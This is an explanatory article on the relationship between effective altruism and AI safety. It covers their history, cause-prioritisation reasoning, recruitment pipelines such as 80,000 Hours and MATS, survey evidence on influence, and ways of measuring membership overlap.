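# Effective altruism and AI safety: how people, priorities and institutions pass between the two communities

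## What the two communities are and how they came to overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. AI safety is technical, policy and organisational work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the first people to work on AI safety for a living belonged to EA, and much of their funding came from EA donors. Since about 2023, people in both communities have argued over how close the two should remain.

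### Effective altruism: ideas, people, organisations

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), defines it in *Defining Effective Altruism* (2019) as both an intellectual project and a practical one. The first is to work out how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", and the second is to act on the answer. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. The definition doesn't require people to give away a set share of their income. It also doesn't name any causes, so someone could accept it and still conclude that AI safety should get no money.

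A cause area is a broad problem to which people devote money or careers, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. Cause prioritisation means comparing these areas to decide which should get more. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) interviewed people in the movement for *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* and found that most disagreement inside EA is about this step.

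EA is also a community, or as MacAskill (2017) puts it in *Effective Altruism*, "an idea with a community built around it". The community's customs and makeup go beyond what the definition of EA requires. Many members pledge at least a tenth of their income, and they meet at conferences, share houses and argue on online forums. Surveys that Taillandier and colleagues cite found that members are mostly young, white, male and highly educated, and that 46% are vegan.

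The best-known EA organisations are the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and the main forum; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge; and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. People disagree about how far these organisations direct everyone else. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) describes hundreds of organisations under a small group of leaders. The heads of EA organisations prefer to describe a looser movement. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, welcomes EA's lack of a leader. Gleiberman is more convincing about conference places and grants, since a few organisations do hand those out. But these organisations have no control over a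 nurse who reads a book about EA and sends a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity.

So a call for AI safety to "leave EA" might mean dropping an argument about how to do good, a set of friends, or a funder. A person can drop any one of these and keep the others.

### AI safety: ideas, people, organisations

The borders of AI safety are less settled. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin *What Is AI Safety?* with a simple account, on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. This account would include work on biased hiring software, but they point out that it fits badly with how many researchers and organisations in the field talk. The quarrel over EA mostly concerns narrower work on severe harms from advanced systems, including human extinction.

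Some of EA's sharpest critics are among the people who study the present-day harms of AI, work often called "AI ethics". One of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that EA was driving the agenda of AI research and setting off a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'"

The ideas behind AI safety require only the beliefs that advanced AI could do severe harm and that work now can make this less likely, neither of which is about charity. The AI safety community is more mixed than EA. Some members came through EA groups, and others came from the rationalist forums, above all LessWrong, where people discuss how to reason well and where AI has long been a favourite subject. Others came from machine learning or government. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, treats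 safety as an ordinary part of engineering that his discipline had left out.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes the strongest case for seeing the overlapping groups as one community. It argues that they have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, sustained by forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This description fits the field as it stood around 2022, but is less accurate for civil servants and company engineers who joined later, many of whom never passed through those forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

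### A short history to 2023

Organised worry about AI is older than EA. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000. Its founders were transhumanists, who hope to change the human condition through technology, and they wanted to prepare for machines more intelligent than humans. By 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The name "effective altruism" also had earlier uses. In the comments on MacAskill (2014), *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, readers trace the phrase to a wiki page from January 2003, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer at the Singularity Institute, recalls using "effective altruist" once in 2007.

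Toby Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, and its early members promised a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. The two groups wanted an umbrella charity to let them hire staff, and in December 2011 about seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill had expected the name to appear only on legal documents.

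Gleiberman contends that AI was part of EA's plan from the beginning, and that EA emphasized global poverty to the public while its core members focused on AI and the far future. The dates give this some support. Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, and in 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were then often persuaded by the arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman drew on 4,836 public documents but did no interviews, so the evidence is good on what interested the founders and weaker on what they meant to conceal.

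The people who would later control EA's largest budget had considered AI safety and declined to fund it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong place to donate. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) held that the institute had argued its case badly and that its work might even make a catastrophe more likely. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of its being right was reason enough to fund it. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed, in a comment Karnofsky printed at the top, that the complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear written answer.

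They changed their minds between 2014 and 2016. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The following year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, issued an open letter on AI, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell to spend the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 2016 Karnofsky, who led it, had decided that no academic field held the relevant expertise, so he gave less weight than before to the silence of mainstream experts. That year he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make a bigger "bet" on AI than on any other focus area, though not necessarily in money. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2023 included $30 million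 to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to MIRI.

Growth was fastest in 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* records roughly five times as many connections made at its events as the year before. The Future Fund, a grant-maker attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, brought in new money. FTX's owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then EA's most famous donor. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund dissolved, and EA lost a large donor and much of its good reputation. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

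OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month. During 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the British government set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI systems. Within about half a year, AI safety had an audience and employers independent of EA.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

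None of this explains why people who had set out to buy malaria nets found the case for AI persuasive. The reasoning runs through three tests, which 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* sets out for general readers. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how few people and resources already go to it. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress extra effort would bring. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a more exact version and credits Coefficient Giving with the original. The tests multiply, because together they make up a single quantity:

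value of one more worker = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources from one more worker)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. One more person adds a three-hundredth to the effort if 300 people already work on a problem, but only a three-thousandth if 3,000 do. Other things equal, the next recruit is a tenth as valuable once a field has grown tenfold. 80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns like these the most plausible pattern for broad problems, but allows that returns may rise while fewer than about a hundred people are involved.

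The case for prioritising AI risk starts with its scale. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a small probability means a large expected loss. That probability is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. It also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, gave it 0.38%. Even a 0.38% chance means about 30 million expected deaths.

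80,000 Hours counted about 300 people working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 analysis found 1,100, and 80,000 Hours now guesses that there are a few thousand. That is still a small number for a whole field. One American environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. But by the arithmetic above, the argument from neglectedness is only about a tenth as strong as it was in 2022. Some people in EA never liked relying on it so heavily. *Against neglectedness*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give neglectedness too much weight with too little justification.

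Tractability is the weakest part of the case for AI safety. In 2016 Karnofsky called its importance "extremely high" but its tractability only "reasonable". Most respondents to the 2023 survey thought that alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, was harder than other problems in AI. Nobody can test ways of preventing extinction in trials, as researchers have done with malaria nets, and Taillandier and colleagues conclude that funders justified AI safety mainly by the size of the possible reward. One of their interviewees, who still gave to malaria charities, said of very large expected values that "they are kind of like magic numbers".

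This reasoning often draws on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Longtermism enormously increases the scale term, because extinction would also prevent every later generation. Many EAs came to AI this way. A computer science student told Taillandier and colleagues that he had at first disagreed with the arguments for AI safety because they clashed with what he knew of machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of people who do not yet exist.

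But the argument does not always depend on valuing future generations. 80,000 Hours estimates that the cheapest life-saving health programmes cost around $3,000 per life saved. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, a project that cut that chance by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%, would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through health charities would cost about $240 million. Anyone who accepts those numbers should prefer the AI project if it costs less than that, even if they give no weight to people not yet born. But if the risk were one in a million, the same proportional cut would save only eight lives in expectation, which health charities could do for about $24,000. Only concern for later generations could then justify spending much more on the AI project.

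Timelines, or estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, matter for the same reason. If it is a century away, nearly everyone it endangers is unborn, so the case depends heavily on longtermism. But the people in danger are alive today if it is ten years away, and someone with no opinion on population ethics can worry about AI much as they would about a pandemic. 80,000 Hours now expects powerful systems sooner than it once did. Short timelines don't make the thousandth part in the example any less of a guess, however, and the conclusion still depends on that figure, so a donor who thinks it is really a millionth should keep buying nets.

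### Barnes's question

Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, posted two diagrams on the EA Forum and labelled them "rough speculation". The first covered the years up to about 2022. It showed global health and animal welfare as fields that overlapped with EA but also existed independently, and AI safety as a field that had grown up within EA. In the second, AI safety had outgrown its place within EA. Barnes asked whether EA should keep enlarging the field or become distinct from it, and leaned towards the latter, with AI safety growing among machine learning researchers and EA growing in other causes and as a movement in its own right. Ideally, in Barnes's view, EA would have the same relationship with AI safety that it already has with global health.

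One commenter on Barnes's post estimated that EA spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent that year on development assistance for health alone. Global health specialists who tire of EA therefore have plenty of other places to go, and the commenter feared that more of them would leave if AI dominated the conversation. Another commenter had asked the organisers of an EA conference in Boston whether it was worth attending for global health, and learned that about 10% of attendees would focus on it. A third compared EA to a university, which still has a purpose after each class of students graduates.

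Some readers objected to the diagrams. One asked what they were based on besides the intuition of someone who spends time on a forum full of AI posts. Another observed that many "EA" AI safety people have no interest in comparing causes and simply fear a near-term threat, so membership was a poor guide to belief even then. The first diagram also simplifies the past, since the Singularity Institute was nine years old when Giving What We Can began. Nor has most of EA's money gone to AI. In an AFP report carried by eNCA in November 2026, as the Trump administration was attacking EA over AI, CEA head Zachary Robinson said that global health had received much more money than AI for many years.

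Barnes's question is unresolved. The answer depends on how many people still enter AI safety through EA and on what each community would lose if they stopped.

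## How people move from effective altruism into AI safety work

People in both communities call the route into AI safety a pipeline, meaning the steps from first contact with an idea to paid work on it. The usual steps are encountering the argument, taking an introductory course or joining a student group, attending a conference or getting career advice, doing a training fellowship, and getting a job. Many people skip a step or take them in a different order. The sequence is still useful for Barnes's question because EA organisations have been more prominent at the early steps than at the later ones.

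### From first contact to a job

People mostly first encounter effective altruism (EA) informally. In a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of about 200 people in or near longtermist work, the median age at which respondents first heard of EA or related ideas was 20. A friend, partner or other acquaintance had some part in 36% of these first encounters, and no single person had introduced more than two respondents. Others had found a book, a blog, a philosophy class or the 80,000 Hours website. Video now reaches many more people. The first long film on AI from 80,000 Hours had 5.1 million views by September 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025).

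In courses and groups, newcomers read about AI risk, debate it and meet others who are considering the same careers. On campuses, both EA groups and AI safety groups offer this. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

Experienced people take an interest in newcomers' plans at conferences and on advice calls. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. Its advisers talk through a person's doubts, then recommend programmes or make introductions.

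Training fellowships let people try AI safety work. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which offers twelve weeks of mentored research, with funding, housing and an office in Berkeley or London. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places in summer 2026, up from 878 applications three cohorts earlier. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, more than the 1,100 people working in the whole field by the 2025 count.

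The last step is a job at a research non-profit, AI company, government body or grant-maker, often found with help from contacts made earlier.

Catherine Brewer took a typical route through EA. Asya Bergal (2026) tells Brewer's story and eight others in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university while searching online for career advice, read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, and joined the EA group at Oxford. Brewer became interested in AI by arguing with friends there who already worried about it. A member of the group suggested a summer fellowship on AI risk. Brewer then did another at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and applied to Open Philanthropy on graduating.

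Adam Kaufman doesn't mention EA in his account of how he came to work on AI safety. He had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the university's AI safety team and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Kaufman then did the MATS research programme at Redwood, took time off from his degree, and has worked at Redwood since.

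Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of recruitment and training, and MATS is one of the team's largest grantees. So Kaufman's route into AI safety went through a programme that depends on EA's largest funder, though he may never have needed EA ideas to follow it.

### The 2020 survey

The most detailed evidence on what brought people in is now six years old. It comes from a survey that Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know which community-building efforts had worked so that it could make better grants. Between September and November 2020, they invited 242 people to take the survey, and 217 did. Each respondent could keep $200 or send it to charity, and Rose guesses that most needed about three hours to finish.

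Despite its excellent response rate, the survey can't show what share of AI safety workers came through EA, because of how Rose and Zabel drew up the list of people to invite. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend others whose careers they thought especially valuable. It also looked for people who knew EA or related ideas, or someone in the community, well enough that the questions wouldn't seem strange. A machine learning researcher who took up safety after reading technical papers and knew nobody in EA would probably not have been invited. The survey compares influences on people most of whom EA and its neighbours had already reached, including some who worked on biosecurity or on building EA itself. By Open Philanthropy's count, 61% of respondents had studied at one of fifteen top universities.

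Rose scored influence in four ways. Respondents first wrote freely about whatever had increased their expected positive impact on the world, then chose the four most important factors. Rose counted how many people mentioned each factor anywhere in these answers, and what share of the 867 top choices it received. Next, respondents rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, works and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into "impact points", giving 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracting the same amounts for hindrance. Finally, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

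Each of the four measures also had a weighted version, in which people counted for more if Open Philanthropy's advisers expected their careers to do more good. An answer of "helped a lot" added 400 points if the person's weight was 40 and 100 points if it was 10. Rose admitted that ranking people's careers like this "felt weird and risky", and only a small group saw the weights.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reported that seven influences did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university EA groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, did as well on some measures but much worse on others. OpenAI's weighted scores were high because its own employees tended to have large weights and to credit their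 employer. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit given to student and local groups.

No item on the list received more than a tenth of the impact points. The highest-scoring item received about 40 times as many as the lowest, a more even result than Rose and Zabel had expected. They had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter more than a hundred times as much as the rest.

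The rankings also depended on how Rose asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they wrote freely. Rose told readers to mostly ignore the high ranking, because Open Philanthropy had run the survey and could see who had written each answer. In 50 forms that Rose checked closely, about a fifth of respondents had named one organisation, work or meeting place among their top factors, then preferred a different one after seeing the list. The free-form answers are the safer guide because nobody suggested them. Only 45% to 50% of the top factors in them had a clear link to EA or related ideas, a modest share for a group chosen partly for its closeness to EA. The others were things like a supportive family or an open mind.

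### What later surveys add

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. It asked them to name the four greatest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal reports that a university group appeared in 25% of answers, 80,000 Hours in 20%, EA Global and its regional conferences in 12%, and Yudkowsky's writing in 11%. At least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding appeared in 60%.

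Programmes devoted to AI safety were rarely mentioned. Redwood, which ran training camps for programmers, had nine mentions, MATS had six and the online version of the AI Safety Fundamentals course had five, compared with 38 for the EA conferences alone. This is good evidence that EA institutions recruited more of the people in the grant-maker's network in those years than specialised ones did. The margin is uncertain because the table combines all university groups, some of which were AI safety groups.

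Bergal says that the 2023 survey answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect and when MATS had only just begun. This lag is normal for surveys of this kind. People in the 2020 sample typically came to the advisers' notice two to four years after first hearing of EA, so most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. Bergal's impression is that EA was the more common way into AI safety before 2023 and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. That seems right, given how many books, films and courses on AI now don't mention EA, but nobody has repeated the survey to check.

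Bergal has an interest in the 60% figure, since Bergal argues in the post that more people should do the work that Bergal's team funds. Bergal is open about this, and warns that the survey found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing and that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. 80,000 Hours repeats the finding in its article on field-building, but it is one of those grantees and thanks Bergal for comments on the draft, so the article shouldn't count as separate evidence.

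80,000 Hours has also surveyed its own users. In an early survey, 66 of 205 people (32%) said that engaging with 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly. 80,000 Hours then asked what each person had intended before and after, and staff judged which changes were large enough to count. Asking about earlier intentions at least helps identify people who had already decided on a path, such as a PhD in machine learning, before reading an article that recommended it.

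The 2022 user survey has higher numbers but a weaker sample. Asked which EA-related resource had most influenced their careers, 61% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours and 7% chose CEA. But 80,000 Hours recruited respondents through its own newsletter, podcast, website and advertisements. It also contacted people listed in an internal "wins" channel, where staff recorded those who credited 80,000 Hours with helping them get a job. The sample therefore overrepresents satisfied users. The more useful result is that 61% of respondents had heard of EA before they came across 80,000 Hours, so it can't have introduced most of them to EA.

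In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours cites the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire open to the whole movement, in which 59% of respondents called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in EA. This is weak evidence about how people enter AI safety, because many respondents work on other causes or have jobs unconnected to EA. Specialists who entered AI safety without EA would also have had no reason to take the survey.

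The review's figures on jobs are more relevant. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job, or in some cases a grant or volunteer project, through its job board in 2024, and thinks it may have missed up to two-thirds of the true number. It also searches for candidates and sends lists of them to employers. Since 2023 it has done 491 of these searches and learned of 24 placements in which a search made some difference. For 15 cases in the first half of 2025, it checked that the employer was not already considering the person and that the person had not applied another way.

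That check makes the 15 cases the strongest evidence in the review, though they are few. 80,000 Hours thinks these posts would probably have stayed empty otherwise. Some of the people hired might still have found another AI safety job a month later, in which case the search helped the employer without adding them to the field.

### Training programmes and their alumni

Alumni records show more about where people went than why. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 72 people from the first four MATS programmes described their current work, and 78% of them said they were working on AI alignment or control. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on either, to about 90%, if all of them did.

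Other evidence points to the upper part of that range. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, instead of relying on a survey. Clay's preliminary result was that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. MATS reports the same percentage for its alumni who finished before 2025, and says a tenth of them have co-founded an AI safety or security start-up. Clay also found that more than 10% of fellows went on to a second fellowship, which may mean that the training is in stages or that there are more trained people than jobs.

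Not everyone who leaves for an AI company works on safety. MATS listed three early alumni who described their work as "AI capabilities", meaning work to make systems more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In the comments on Bergal's post, someone from MATS said that eight alumni now work in safety for each one in capabilities. The same commenter guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about a hundred new capabilities researchers, but thought ten was also plausible. On either estimate, eight to one is a large net gain. It would be a net loss only if one capabilities researcher did more harm than eight safety researchers could offset.

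MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and had 123 replies. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together outnumber it, and MATS concluded that connections and credentials matter more than skills. A fellowship makes the field more capable when it teaches people to do research. If it mainly certifies people who could already do it, it helps employers choose among them but doesn't produce a new researcher each time. MATS treats the survey as evidence about the "upper-bound" of its effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

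BlueDot's figures raise the same problem on a larger scale. 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety jobs. It assumes that the courses made each person around 10% more likely to join the field, a figure chosen to look cautious, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 of those careers. At 2%, BlueDot would be responsible for about 20 careers, and at 30%, for more than 200.

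All these programmes would like to know their counterfactual influence, which is the difference a programme made compared with what the person would have done without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that none of them has measured it. Clay had called the question "The Golden Egg" and asked for help studying it, but the post reports finding nobody who had taken it up. It describes MATS as one of the most transparent programmes, but objects that its alumni survey had no comparison group. The survey also combined the answers "possibly" and "probably" into a single category of counterfactual impact, which hides how sure the alumni were.

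The criticism is fair, and MATS is well placed to answer it. It chooses about 120 fellows from 2,210 applicants, so it admits people who would probably have done well anyway, and an 80% success rate reflects its selection as well as its teaching. But its mentors also rank the applicants, and those who just miss an offer go on a waiting list. They probably resemble the last few fellows admitted, so MATS could compare the two groups. If 80% of those fellows and 60% of the people who just missed out were in AI safety two years later, the programme's effect on such people would be roughly 20 percentage points. Small numbers would make one year's result unreliable, but MATS could combine several cohorts.

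### Why credit is not the same as influence

Suppose that 100 people enter AI safety in a year. Sixty credit programme A and fifty credit programme B, including thirty who credit both. Even if each programme reports its figure honestly, a donor who adds the two figures will get 110 instead of 80, because the thirty are counted twice.

Suppose A closes. The table groups the 100 people by whom they credit and gives a guess at how many in each group would have entered AI safety anyway.

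| Whom they credit | People | Credits to A | Credits to B | Would enter without A (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Both A and B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| B only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 79 |

Suppose that without programme A, most of the people who credit both programmes would still come in through B, and half of those who credit only A would find a substitute, such as another course, a book or a persistent friend. On these guesses, the field would lose 21 people, about a third of the 60 who credit A. It would lose all 60 only if none of them had another way in.

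Dividing the credit prevents double counting but doesn't account for substitutes. If each person who names both programmes counts as half for A and half for B, A gets 45 and B gets 35, for a total of 80. But 45 is still more than twice the number of people the field would lose without A. Open Philanthropy split credit this way when a respondent named two influences together.

The thirty might also have needed both programmes, perhaps because A persuaded them and B trained them. Closing just one of the programmes would then lose all thirty people. Each programme could truthfully count all thirty as its counterfactual influence, and donors should not add those claims together either.

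The career of Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how AI models work internally, shows how hard it is to establish what led even one person into AI safety. He found LessWrong and EA at 14 through a Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky. At 17 or 18 he went to a summer camp on rationality, and at Cambridge he made friends through the EA group. He expected to go into finance. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was certain about it, and put him in touch with people in the field. After graduating he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three AI safety internships instead, and then accepted an offer from Anthropic.

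80,000 Hours lists Nanda among the career changes on its website, and Bergal uses his story as evidence for recruitment in general. The camp and the Cambridge group could also claim credit for his move. He told Bergal that he already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to but had lacked the initiative to contact them, so the call may be the reason he wrote to anyone. Nanda can't know what he would have done without it, so any number he gave in a survey would be a guess.

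Such guesses are probably too high overall. When a survey asks whether an organisation helped them, people who feel grateful to it may instead report whether they like it, as Rose suspected some had done in 2020. People also tend to remember a series of accidents as a story with causes. And the surveys mostly reach people who stayed. Someone who went to one meeting of an EA group, disliked the people and gave up on AI safety would rarely appear in the results. The 2020 answers give slight evidence of this, since the respondents had more negative feelings about organisations and writing from the rationalist community than about the others, even though they had stayed.

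But some errors understate effective altruism's influence. People forget a talk they heard at 18, and they rarely credit the donor who paid for the room. If an alumna of programme A founds programme B, people who credit B for their entry into the field may never have heard of A. Many people who find jobs through a website never report it.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure influence on timing. Brewer thinks that friends at Oxford who already worried about AI brought forward the decision to take it seriously by about six months. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. A programme that adds nobody to the field but gets 100 people to join six months earlier produces 50 extra years of work, as much as five people who each stay for ten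 years. That is worth having, particularly for anyone who expects powerful AI soon, but it is much less than 100 extra careers.

The surveys support a fairly strong answer to Barnes's question for the period up to about 2022, when EA groups, conferences and career advice were among the main influences on the AI safety workers whom grant-makers knew. They support only a weak claim about the present. If EA stopped bringing people into AI safety, the field would lose fewer people than now credit EA, because BlueDot, the AI safety groups and widespread public alarm about AI could replace some of its influence, but nobody has the data to say how many fewer.

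### From AI safety into EA

People also move from AI safety into effective altruism. Someone who starts out worried about AI may meet effective altruists at work or on LessWrong, come to like their way of comparing problems, and end up giving to malaria charities. No good data exist on how often this happens.

The closest figures are about how people first came across these ideas. In the 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents (6%) described discovering two sets of ideas separately, often rationality and EA or Bostrom's work and EA, and only later learning that they were connected. Rose had not asked about this and thought the true share was much higher. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 4% of respondents had first learned of EA through LessWrong.

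Neither figure measures movement from AI safety into EA. LessWrong covers much besides AI, and a person can read Bostrom without working on anything he recommends. It can also be hard to tell which came first. A survey could record Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, as having moved in either direction. He read LessWrong at school but didn't expect powerful AI soon until he came across the idea again through EA around 2020. He helped run an EA group during his physics doctorate, and moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI.

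Both surveys also drew their respondents from people who already had some connection with EA or 80,000 Hours, so they can show how some of those people arrived, but not what proportion of AI safety workers later take up EA. To measure that, someone would have to find newcomers to AI safety with no EA background and follow up after a few years to ask whether they had joined an EA group, taken a giving pledge or begun to support another cause. MATS and BlueDot have the contact lists to do this. The question has become more important since 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025 and began trying to reach "AI-first" audiences, whose interest starts with AI and who may not know that EA exists.

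## How overlapping membership and referrals shape the field's growth

The influence surveys record how people got into AI safety. They can't show how many people in the field belong to EA now, or whether employers' hiring habits keep that number high. Researchers would need to define EA membership before they could answer either question.

### Five measures of overlap

A researcher counting the overlap would look for people who work on AI safety and who also call themselves EAs, hold EA views, attend EA events or take money from an EA-linked funder. Many people meet all five conditions and would be counted under any of these measures. The choice of measure matters a great deal for people like the four invented examples in this table.

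| Person | Calls self an EA | Holds EA views | Attends EA events | Has EA-linked funding | Works on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant who rejects EA and its label | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil servant who goes to EA Global only to meet AI researchers | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety researcher at an AI company who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities but dropped the label after FTX | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
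| Accountant at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of these people work on AI safety. If only people who call themselves EAs count, the EA share of this three-person field is zero. The share is one third using only views, only event attendance or only funding, though each test picks out a different person. If meeting any one test is enough, all three are EAs.

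Critics who say that EA dominates AI safety often cite funding as evidence. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The recipients include universities, and the article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. If receiving a grant counted as membership, Transformer, which published the criticism, would itself be part of EA. Although a grant is good evidence that someone depends on EA donors, it is poor evidence of what that person believes. Event attendance is probably the most useful measure for studying hiring, because people who meet at events may later recommend each other.

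People also confuse the share of EAs who work on AI safety with the share of AI safety workers who are EAs. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that there are 10,000 EAs and 2,000 AI safety workers, and that 600 people are both. Then 6% of EAs work on AI safety, but 30% of AI safety workers are EAs. Now suppose AI safety grows to 6,000 workers, of whom 1,200 are EAs, while EA stays the same size. The share of EAs who work on AI safety has doubled to 12%, while the share of AI safety workers who are EAs has fallen to 20%. The complaint that AI is taking over EA and the claim that AI safety is outgrowing EA could therefore both be true.

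### AE Studio's surveys of the two communities

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had grant funding, and EAs if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

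AE Studio meant its EA survey for people who did no technical alignment work, but EAs could take its alignment survey. The results therefore can't show how much the two groups overlap. They are more useful for comparing alignment researchers with EAs who work on other things.

Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the EAs were older than that. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the EAs. About 80% of the EAs described themselves as progressive to some extent, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. The two samples together included six conservatives. EAs scored higher on compassion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, while alignment researchers put more weight on individual liberty.

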